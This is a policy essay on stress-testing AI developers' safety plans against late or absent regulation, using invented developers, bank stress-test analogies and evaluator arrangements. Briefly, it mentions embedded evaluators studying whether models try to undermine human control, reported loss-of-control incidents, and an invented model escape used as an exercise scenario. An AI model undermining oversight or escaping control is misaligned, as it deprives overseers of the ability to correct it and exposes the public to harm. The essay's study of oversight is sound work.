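Late rules could also be too weak to help. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a weak rule can make AI less safe. In this model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist company adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then agree how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety, and the specialist can add more. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

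In the paper's example, all the cost and revenue factors equal 1. If the companies share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach the minimum anyway and will still make a tiny profit. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than without the rule, and the developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245. A minimum just above 0.375 would also lead the developer to stop investing, and would make the product about a quarter less safe than without the rule.

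Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak minimum has this effect. They also find that well-placed rules can help everyone. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. Both would have preferred this outcome from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its share.

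The model assumes that customers pay for safety, but they are more likely to pay for a reliable medical product than for protection against a pandemic that would mostly harm other people. It also assumes that companies always obey the rules, and it leaves out rival developers. The model gives testers a reason to specify who must follow late rules, though it does not show that such rules are more likely to be weak. For instance, if an AI system gave dangerous advice in a hospital, Congress might hurriedly set a low safety standard for medical software companies and none for the developer of the underlying AI model. That developer could then spend less on safety than it did before the law.

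## Applying the scenarios to a developer's safety plan

After defining the scenarios, a tester follows a safety plan through each one to find out how long dangerous models would be in use without their planned safeguards, and what it would cost to avoid that. Most of the method comes from the climate tests, but nobody seems to have tried the full procedure on an AI developer.

### The procedure

1. List the plan's promises. For each one, the tester notes what triggers it, any condition about governments or competitors, and who decides whether the condition holds.
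2. Set the dates. Each scenario needs a month in which the model crosses a capability threshold, a month in which its safeguards are ready, the months in which rivals release similar models, and a month in which the rule takes effect, if it ever does.
3. Go through the scenario month by month and work out which promises apply. If the wording lets the developer either wait or go ahead, the tester runs both versions.
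4. Measure the result.
5. Ask the developer how it would respond.
6. Run the scenario again with that response included, and let the rivals respond too.

The first run holds the plan fixed, as the Bank of England's test did. When the developer's managers do respond, they should know only what they would know at that point in the scenario, because foresight would make the delay look less harmful.

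Rivals' responses matter because many promises depend on them. A developer might respond to a bad result by adding safeguards early, which could trigger a competitor's promise to match them. It might also release its model sooner, and its rivals could then hurry as well. The tester would not see either effect after a single run.

### What to measure

Banks measure stress test results in lost money, but a developer's own losses would leave out most of the harm from a dangerous model.

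A simple alternative is the unprotected period, the time a model above a capability threshold is in use without its planned safeguards. The tester needs only dates to calculate it, but six months of use by 1,000 vetted researchers then counts the same as six months of use by the general public. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests correcting for this by multiplying the harm from a model by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if the weights are public. If the factor for vetted researchers were 0.1, their six months would count as 0.6 months.

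The unprotected period also ends on the day the developer switches on the safeguards, even if attackers bypass them a week later. If the model's weights are public, the period may never end.

The tester can measure the downside of caution in months of paused use, when a developer has a finished model but does not use it. Without some such measure, releasing nothing would always score best. This measure does not account for how much people needed the model. Withdrawing a model already in use usually does more damage than holding back a new one, so the tester should record the months for each separately.

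A third possibility is to count the safeguards the developer has planned but not paid for. If the plan needs 40 engineers for a year and the company has hired 25, it is short by 15 engineer-years. The tester can measure this long before any model crosses a threshold, so it gives the earliest warning. However, spending is an imperfect measure of protection, because a small team might find a cheap fix and a company could relabel its ordinary security work as safeguards.

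Experts can also estimate the harm itself. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies continued their existing practices, and at about 12% with pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

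Saeri and colleagues stress that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to real frequencies, although that gap of about 10 percentage points looks like the sort of result a policy test should produce. They also described the precautions in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Giving experts a dated scenario instead would remove some of the confusion but would not make them better at predicting catastrophes.

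Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm AI adds by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from a success, then subtracting the same product for a world without AI. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, each success does $50 million of damage, and an unprotected model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%. Expected harm rises from $50 million a year to $150 million, so six unprotected months add about $50 million. But an average can hide a small chance of an enormous loss, and safety frameworks exist mainly to prevent such losses.

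### An invented example

Alder is a fictional AI developer. Its next model will cross a threshold for biological weapons in month 12, and the safeguards for that model will be ready in month 20. Under its plan, Alder promises to hold the model back only if its rivals have comparable safeguards, and they will not add any until a law requires it. In the three scenarios, the law arrives in month 6, in month 18, or never. If it arrives, it covers models already in use as well as new ones.

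If the law arrives in month 6, Alder has to wait from month 12 to month 20 to use the model, and never uses it without safeguards. If the law arrives in month 18, Alder uses the model without safeguards for six months and must then withdraw it for two. If no law arrives, Alder uses the model without safeguards for all eight months.

Now suppose Alder does not expect an early law and spends less on safeguards, so they are not ready until month 26. The table compares both versions with a developer that waits for its safeguards whatever its rivals do.

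| Plan | Law in month 6 | Law in month 18 | No law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rivals, safeguards in month 20 | 0 months unprotected, 8 paused | 6 unprotected, 2 paused | 8 unprotected, 0 paused |
| Match rivals, safeguards in month 26 | 0 unprotected, 14 paused | 6 unprotected, 8 paused | 14 unprotected, 0 paused |
| Always wait, safeguards in month 20 | 0 unprotected, 8 paused | 0 unprotected, 8 paused | 0 unprotected, 8 paused |

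The unprotected and paused months in each cell of a row add up to the same total, which is the gap between the threshold and the safeguards. The law and the promise to match rivals only determine how that gap is divided between the two. Only earlier safeguards can shorten the gap.

Under the late law, the unprotected period lasts six months even if the developer spends less, because the law ends it in month 18. But spending less raises the number of paused months from two to eight, and by then customers have come to depend on the model. Counting only unprotected months would make the cheaper plan look just as good.

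Alder has a financial reason to choose the cheaper plan if it doubts that a law is coming. With that plan's slower safeguards, Alder would lose six more months of use if a law arrives in month 6 or month 18, and no extra months if no law arrives. Suppose the slower safeguards save as much money as two months of use would earn. The cheaper plan is then the better financial choice if the chance of a law is below one third, because a one-third chance of losing six months of use is an expected loss of two months. So if managers expect regulation to be late or absent, the public may lose protection years before anyone knows whether the managers were right.

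The developer that always waits has no such reason. If its safeguards took until month 26, it would lose six more months of use in every scenario, so its incentive to finish them quickly does not depend on what Congress does. Looking only at how an unconditional promise affects the release date would miss this advantage.

But the developer would have to keep its promise through eight months of waiting, and the delays that companies accepted in 2026 lasted only weeks. By month 17, its rivals would have been selling similar models for five months. When the tester asks how the developer would respond, the most useful question may be whether its board would still keep the promise.

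### Three developers who cite each other

Other developers' models are also dangerous in this world. Suppose two more invented developers, Birch and Cedar, cross the same threshold as Alder in months 13 and 14. Each company needs eight months to finish its safeguards, and no law ever takes effect. All three go ahead anyway because the others are doing so.

A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so the tester should count the months in which at least one is available.

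| Who waits for safeguards | Months with an unprotected model available |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| Only Alder | 9 |
| Only Birch | 10 |
| Only Cedar | 9 |
| All three | 0 |

Alder can truthfully argue that waiting eight months would make the public safer for only one month. Birch can argue that its model makes no difference, because Alder's and Cedar's models are available for the whole period anyway. The three marginal contributions add up to two months, yet the companies could remove all ten by waiting together. A law in month 18 would cut the total from ten months to six, a bigger improvement than any company could make alone.

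In month 12, Alder is the first to cross the threshold, so it has no existing model to cite. It would have to argue that Birch's model is coming next month. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that counting competitors' expected models could make each company reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

The count of ten months also assumes that one unprotected model is as bad as three. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that this is unlikely for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, because accidents increase as more people use unsafe models. For accidents, then, the three companies might add a total of 24 months of unprotected use, a third of it from Alder. Even for deliberate misuse, an attacker might combine models with different strengths and do more harm than any one of them would allow.

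Companies can also misjudge each other. Before relaxing its safeguards, Birch would have to know that Cedar's model was as capable as its own and less protected. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some protections secret and struggle to assess even their own models. A tester could include a run in which Cedar has good safeguards that Birch can't see. Birch would then relax its own safeguards in the mistaken belief that Cedar's model was less protected, creating a danger that didn't exist before.

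The problem gets worse over several releases. Suppose three companies each release a new model every six months, and each accepts a model that adds up to 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe compared with the riskiest model already available. After three years, the risk could be 18 points higher, even though every release met its company's standard. Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one careless release leads many companies to relax their safeguards at once.

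A fixed baseline would expose the gradual version. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as 2023 technology, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Measured from 2023, the last of the 18 releases would count as at least 18 points, not 1. A moving baseline is especially dangerous when weights are public because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, nobody can withdraw them, so the risk they add to the baseline is permanent.

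### Working back from failure

All of these runs start from a scenario and end with a result, whereas a reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to the scenarios that could cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that reverse stress testing suits agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because analysts usually can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

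On 31 July 2026, the ECB published the results of a reverse stress test of 110 banks (ECB press release, 2026). It told the banks to assume that their main capital ratio had fallen by at least 3 percentage points, and asked each to invent a geopolitical crisis that would cause such a loss. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB, 2026) explains that the ECB chose a figure somewhat above the typical loss in past bad years, 2.25 to 2.5 points. The banks described wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and energy shortages, and differed considerably over which mattered most to them.

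For Alder, failure could mean having a dangerous model in use without safeguards for more than three months. There is no history of AI catastrophes from which to derive that figure, so somebody has to choose it. Working backwards gives several ways to reach it:

- The law arrives after month 15, while Alder's rivals still have no safeguards.
- The law arrives in month 6, but no agency enforces it.
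- The model crosses the threshold in month 2, four months before even the early law.
- Alder's tests miss the crossing for more than three months.
- The safeguards are ready on time, but attackers quickly learn to get past them.

So if Alder expected the law in month 6, a delay of just over nine months would break its plan, and the tester did not need to assume years of inaction by Congress. A developer that always waited would survive the first three cases if it kept its promise, but not the last two, because it would not know that it had to wait or that its safeguards had failed. An early law might not help in those two cases, where better tests and repeated attempts to break the safeguards would do more.

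A test of a developer could usefully borrow the ECB's rule that banks could not assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved. The ECB also asked banks how they would limit the damage, and 59% said they might suspend or cut dividends, while 40% planned to sell loans or other assets. Some of the plans looked too optimistic for a crisis in which many banks would be selling at once. Alder, Birch and Cedar would have the same problem if all three planned to hire the same few outside testers in month 18.

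Some banks needed a much more severe crisis than others to reach the required loss. The ECB warns that this can mean either that a bank is safe or that its models are not sensitive enough to adverse conditions. Similarly, if a developer finds that only a long chain of unlikely events would break its safety plan, the plan may be sound or the developer's analysis may understate the risks.

A reverse test also depends on the imagination of the people doing it. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. Only about a quarter explicitly mentioned a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The ECB replies that it had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one. That is reasonable, but an AI developer could just as easily overlook its worst weakness. Asking outsiders to write some of the failure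 scenarios would help.

### Can anyone estimate the inputs?

The example assumes that the model crosses the threshold in month 12 and that the safeguards work from month 20. Real developers know neither date with any confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. A critic could fairly say that a table of exact months gives a false impression of precision if the inputs are guesses.

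Cyberattacks are among the easier dangers to measure, but even there it is uncertain when AI crosses a threshold. Anterola and colleagues use a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. Two leading models from February 2026 each failed all ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two attempts out of ten, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten, up from three out of ten in an earlier evaluation. One of the February models might already have had the ability, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in nine.

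Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how much computing power the testers let it use. Success rates kept rising as models got more, with no sign of levelling off. A model could therefore stay below the threshold in a test with little computing power but exceed it when a well-funded attacker gives it more.

These errors do not cancel out because, as Bova and colleagues explain, a test of this kind can only give a lower limit on what a model can do. A failed attempt does not prove that the ability is missing. Competition can make the bias worse by leaving too little time or money to build good tests. A tester should therefore allow more room for an early crossing than for a late one.

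It is even harder to establish how well the safeguards work. Somebody would have to measure how often attackers get past the filters, steal accounts or pass identity checks under a false name. Anterola and colleagues have to assume these rates. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models nine kinds of attack, warns against using its figures directly for decisions without further validation, partly because language models made some of the estimates.

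### Ranges and rankings

A tester can replace each date with a range and compare plans instead of predicting outcomes. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends a version of this called robust decision making, in which analysts try each strategy in hundreds of plausible futures and look for those where it fails.

Suppose that Alder's model crosses the threshold between months 9 and 15, and its safeguards are ready between months 18 and 24. Spending less still delays the safeguards by six months.

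| Plan | Unprotected months, law in month 18 | Paused months, law in month 18 | Unprotected months, no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rivals, normal spending | 3 to 9 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 15 |
| Match rivals, lower spending | 3 to 9 | 6 to 12 | 9 to 21 |
| Always wait, normal spending | 0 | 3 to 15 | 0 |

The ranges are wide, and without a law those of the two matching plans overlap between 9 and 15 months. The cheaper plan is still six months worse in every run, because both plans face the same crossing date and technical difficulties. As in the bank tests, the comparison is more reliable than the totals, so the tester should compare the plans run by run and not just publish two ranges.

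A developer can also rank its options without guessing how likely a law is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) rates possible preparations in a set of scenarios without giving any scenario more weight than another. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 different models by their regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy would have. It selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

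Alder could apply this to its spending decision. The cheaper plan saves the equivalent of two months of use but loses six more months if a law arrives, so Alder would then regret it by four months. If no law arrives, Alder would regret normal spending by two months. Normal spending has the smaller maximum regret, so Alder should choose it even if it has no idea how likely a law is. The answer would change only if the cheaper plan saved more than three months' worth of revenue. Managers could probably tell whether it would save that much, even without an exact figure. Counting harm to the public, which this calculation leaves out, would strengthen the case for normal spending.

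Some conclusions about harm also hold when the estimates behind them are far off. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but accept that the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their central estimate implies that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion a year. If the lowest baseline is right, the increase is about $13 billion, still far more than the $1 billion they use as a benchmark. That benchmark is only a rough guide, since it comes from laws about single incidents.

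The same method can also give an estimate of how effective safeguards would have to be. Under the central assumptions, restrictions would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion. An auditor could then check whether a company came anywhere near that target. However, whether a particular scheme for trusted users is safe enough depends on the assumptions, so the method can settle only some decisions.

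### Where rankings fail

The comparison between Alder's two budgets assumes that both produce equally good safeguards. Suppose instead that the safeguards ready in month 20 stop only half of all attacks, while those that take six months longer stop 95%. If no law arrives by month 36, the quicker plan leaves the public fully exposed for 8 months and half exposed for 16, which is equivalent to 16 unprotected months. The slower plan leaves the public fully exposed for 14 months and 5% exposed for 10, which is equivalent to 14.5. The slower plan is now better, and varying the dates alone would not have shown this. A tester who knows almost nothing about how well the safeguards work can't rank these plans.

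The plan that always waits is hard to rank for a different reason. It has the shortest unprotected period in the table, but if Birch and Cedar go ahead, eight months of waiting by Alder protect the public for only one extra month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether Alder's example would slow the other two. Wider date ranges would not help answer this, because it is about how people would respond.

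Finally, the best plan in a ranking may still be unacceptable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are useful in many scenarios, but says many of them may not be ready in time if AI advances as fast as some company leaders expect. If Alder's model crossed the threshold in month 3 and nobody could build adequate safeguards before month 20, a ranking would still put one plan first. To decide whether Alder should use the model at all, somebody would need to estimate how much harm could result from 17 months without adequate safeguards, and nobody can yet give a defensible estimate for biological weapons.

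## Who could run the test and what its results could change

Supervisors could require banks to take part in the climate tests because the law already gave them authority over those banks. There may be no similar authority to require an AI developer to test its safety plans against missing rules, since the missing rules could be the ones that would let somebody order the test.

Running the test early makes this less of a problem. The scenario only assumes that rules are absent, so an authority that exists today could run the test before anyone removes its powers. The Federal Reserve would probably never have run its climate exercise if it had waited two more years, because by then it had left the NGFS.

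### Powers over AI developers

| What a bank supervisor can do | Closest equivalent for AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand internal data | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Put staff inside the firm | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to similar pilots |
| Set one scenario for every firm | Nobody has clear authority to do this |
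| Make a firm act on a bad result | The Commission can fine companies and restrict models, but not because of a hypothetical scenario |

The Commission comes closest to a bank supervisor. The EU AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models for it. But these powers are for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks. The Commission could reasonably ask how a developer's risk assessment would change if a rival dropped its safeguards. A developer might refuse to say what it would do if American rules never arrived, arguing that the act does not require it to plan for that.

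California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make internal documents public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a court case examines past failures and does not test a plan for the future.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic would give independent evaluators' findings some legal force. The Commerce Department could rely on them when asking a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objects that the draft would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard. Even if Congress passed the bill, a court would judge an actual model, and a bad result in a scenario would not be enough to block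 it.

### Four possible testers

| Tester | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything except its rivals' plans | None | Complete, including the freedom to leave out bad results |
| Outside evaluators | From almost an employee's access to a few agreed topics | Separate organisations, but the developer chooses them and may pay them | Depends on the contract |
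| Auditors | The records they need to check compliance | The developer hires them | Depends on the law and the contract |
| A public body | Legal powers, but few staff | Independent of the company, less so of politicians | Limited by confidentiality rules |

A developer could test its own plan without anyone's permission. Judge notes that banks run their own stress tests alongside the regulators' tests, and that a bank's own tests show how well it manages risk. Banks were already running such tests in the 1990s, and regulators built on their methods after 2008. A developer's test could likewise become a template for later ones, even if outsiders had little faith in the result.

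Anthropic's policy offers a slightly more independent route. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about the company's conduct. They must also recommend ways to reduce risk, so a reviewer could recommend testing the plan against late regulation.

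The review can come too late to affect a release. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, then asks for their comments within 30 days. This delay matters less for a test that looks years ahead. Reviews can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report.

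Auditors are not ideal for running the test, because they mainly check whether a company followed its own rules. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of whether developers comply with their own frameworks. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its policy's main procedures. In the earlier example without a law, Alder used a dangerous model for eight months without safeguards and broke no promise, so an auditor could truthfully report that it had complied. Auditors would be more useful for checking the inputs to a test, such as whether Alder had hired the engineers its safeguards required.

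A public body could run the test without an invitation. However, the European Commission also proposes EU laws and may not want to publicise the harm from delaying them. Central banks have more protection from politicians, which makes it easier for them to publish awkward results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

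These are the best terms Anthropic offers evaluators. It puts them in three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four organisations are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company studying whether its models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

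| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Only employees OpenAI has approved, unless it agrees to others |
| Publishing what staff say | No special restriction announced | OpenAI must confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently |
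| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |

For a policy-delay test, conversations with staff matter more than access to models. The tester needs to know when the safeguards will be ready, how many people are working on them and how executives interpret a promise that depends on rivals. An engineer may know that a project is six months late long before any official document records it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so few employees are likely to report a delay.

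OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because the data might look bad, and Apollo can tell readers how the limits affected its conclusions. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A policy-delay test would therefore need a new agreement at OpenAI, while at Anthropic it could fit within METR's existing work on safety practices.

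Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that a team of that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. This is a serious objection to relying on METR to find every dangerous behaviour in Anthropic's models, but testing one safety plan is a much smaller job.

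### Who pays and who chooses

Before 2008, banks that created mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them. The agencies also advised on how to design the securities, then gave top ratings to many that later failed. An AI evaluator could face similar pressure to give favorable results if a developer paid it and could replace it.

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. With a pooled fund, every large developer could pay in according to its revenue and a separate board could assign the evaluators, so a developer that disliked a result could not cancel the evaluator's contract.

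Developers also worry about secrets reaching their rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications in early October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed within days. One idea under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but would also prevent a single team from testing several developers. Separate teams could use the same scenario instead, if someone outside the companies wrote it.

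An outside evaluator with terms like METR's at Anthropic seems the best choice to run a first test. It would know most of what the developer knows, but the developer would not control its conclusions. The developer should run the same scenario separately. Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends this for banks, with supervisors and banks each building their own models. Comparing the two results would show where the developer was more optimistic than its evaluator.

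### One scenario for every developer

Competing AI companies have already taken part in a shared exercise that no law required. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. This pilot assessed the danger from AI agents used inside the companies and did not test the companies' plans against future policy. It does show that one evaluator can collect sensitive material from four rivals and publish a joint report.

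A policy-delay test could give all four developers the same dates for rival models and new laws. Each developer would need its own dates for its safeguards, and probably an extra scenario aimed at its weaknesses.

The choice of scenario also affects whether people take the results seriously. Judge credits part of the 2009 bank test's success to its timing, because regulators could base the scenario on hardships the economy was already suffering. An AI scenario could similarly begin with the Hugging Face break-in and assume that no new law follows. Developers could hardly dismiss that opening as far-fetched. Judge wrote the study for a Microsoft research programme, and Microsoft has an interest in how governments test AI, but this point concerns banking history.

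### Tuning the plan to the scenario

If developers know the scenario in advance, they can adjust their plans to do well in it. According to Informa Connect, once a bank capital formula is stable, banks hire talented people to find ways around it. A stress test is harder to exploit because the scenario changes. The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lacked this advantage because their regulator had to keep the companies fully informed about its model and failed to update it for years.

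Banks have manipulated even the harder tests a little. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that large US banks cut dividends and share buybacks just before a test and paid out more than other banks the rest of the time. But the tests still restrained them. When Citigroup failed the test in 2014, the Federal Reserve blocked its plan to pay out more to shareholders, and the bank's shares fell by about 6%.

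Alder could easily exploit a published scenario in which the law arrives in month 18. It could choose the cheaper plan, which has safeguards ready in month 26, and promise to hold its model back until month 18 whatever its rivals do. In that scenario, the law would then keep the model out of use until the safeguards were ready, so Alder would score zero unprotected months. But the model would be in use without safeguards for six months if the law arrived in month 24, and for eight months if it never arrived.

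The promise does some good, because without it Alder's cheaper plan would leave 14 months unprotected if there were no law. Tuning a plan to a test is harmful only if the improvement disappears when the dates change. The tester could therefore publish the method and a range of possible dates, then draw the actual dates from that range after developers have submitted their plans. A developer that prepared for the whole range would also be preparing for real uncertainty about when a law will arrive.

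### How much to publish

The Systemic Risk Centre favours more disclosure of bank tests but warns that too much encourages strategic behaviour. Disclosing AI test results could also help a terrorist choose when to act, for example if a report showed that Alder's biological safeguards would be missing from month 12 to month 20. The evaluator could publish the ranking of plans, the promises that failed and the length of any gap in safeguards, but give the dates only to the developer and the authorities.

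Publishing the results also puts less useful pressure on AI developers than on banks. Investors sold Citigroup's shares because the failed test meant lower payouts. But an investor in Alder might welcome the cheaper safety plan if no law seemed likely.

A bad result would therefore need a consequence that did not depend on investors. A developer's policy could require that if a test found more than three unprotected months, the board must either pay for faster safeguards or publicly explain why not. Large customers, including governments, could ask for the result before signing a contract. None of these measures would be as strong as stopping a bank's dividends, and the developer could later remove the rule from its policy. But if the policy was published, the public would see the change.

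### Does it take a crisis?

In 1999, international negotiators began work on Basel II, a set of bank capital rules that encouraged stress testing. Countries were still implementing the rules when the 2008 crisis began. The Federal Reserve ran an emergency stress test within months. According to Informa Connect, the test found a total capital shortfall of $75 billion, which was large enough to be believable but small enough not to cause panic.

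AI developers moved quickly after the events of July 2026 too. By mid-November, the two leading companies had agreements with embedded evaluators. Six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent evaluators. Although nobody was killed, the events led companies to let outsiders in, but they didn't lead Congress to set the terms. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same sort of access as employees, but thezvi and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired argue that the November agreements retreat from that promise.

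Evaluators should have a test ready before the next incident, because companies may agree to more in the weeks after it than they would later. Evaluators who still had to design a scenario then could easily miss the opportunity.

During the 2008 crisis, bank regulators could also offer rescue money. AI has no equivalent, but even modest help would make a bad test result easier to act on. For example, if Alder's safeguards were late because it could not find anyone to check them, a shared pool of qualified testers could shorten the wait.

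### When everyone passes

A good result might persuade people that nothing needs to change. American Banker's *Stress testing the stress tests* asks whether a Federal Reserve test that all 32 banks passed was too easy. The banks may have passed because they had spent years building up capital for such tests, but easy tests have misled people before. The worst scenario for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had house prices falling by 13%, and prices actually fell by 18%. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

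An AI test could report the result of a reverse stress test instead of declaring a pass. A finding such as "Alder's plan fails if the law is more than nine months late" gives readers more reason than "Alder passed" to keep checking whether the law is delayed.

A more political objection is that testing plans against absent governance could make absent governance seem acceptable. If a careful developer did well without a law, opponents of regulation could cite the result as proof that companies can regulate themselves. This is a real danger because the result would be correct for that company, even though the public is exposed to every company's models. In the example with Alder, Birch and Cedar, even a late law protected the public far more than Alder did by waiting alone. Testers should publish industry-wide results alongside any single company's, and should include the case in which a law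 arrives on time.

Developers could also use bad results to argue for a law that suits them. A company might say that its plan fails without federal rules, then propose rules that override stricter state laws. That is a good reason to test the plan under the proposed law as well as without it.

### Sharing plans with rivals

Rivals that exchange plans for future products risk breaking competition law. If Alder told Birch that it would hold its model back until month 20, Birch would know it had several months without competition from that model and might raise its prices. An agreement among all three companies to wait could be illegal even if their motive was safety.

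The Bank of England avoided much of this difficulty by collecting each bank's answers separately. Even in the second round, which was about competitors' responses, no bank had to see a rival's plan. An AI evaluator could do the same and publish only combined results.

With so few developers, combined results can still reveal individual companies' answers. If an evaluator published the average release date for Alder and Birch, each could work out the other's date from its own. US competition authorities once had guidance for health care that treated surveys as fairly safe if a third party ran them, the data were at least three months old, and at least five firms contributed to each figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. They withdrew the guidance in 2023, and a survey of four AI companies would have had too few participants to meet it.

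Companies can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint project, and doing so would be sensible here. The legal risk is manageable if the evaluator keeps the companies' plans separate, but much greater if the companies try to act on the results together. If a test showed that the public would be safe only if all three companies waited, they might need a law, or at least official permission, before agreeing to wait.

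### Testing governments too

The length of a regulatory delay depends on governments, but in the scenarios so far, the tester has chosen it. An exercise for officials could provide some evidence. It might start with the invented model escape of March 2028 and give the AI Office, a state attorney general and a group of legislators the information they would have on each day. The exercise could then show how long the officials would take to learn of the escape, decide whether the research exemption applied and find people able to examine the model. If these steps took eight months in total, a tester would have good reason not to assume a two-month delay.

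Governments already run exercises of this kind. Van Loo describes a US rule requiring major airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least once every three years. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, regulators in many countries made power plant operators simulate similar breakdowns. There is some evidence that intense simulations help organisations such as fire crews and air traffic control towers perform better in real emergencies.

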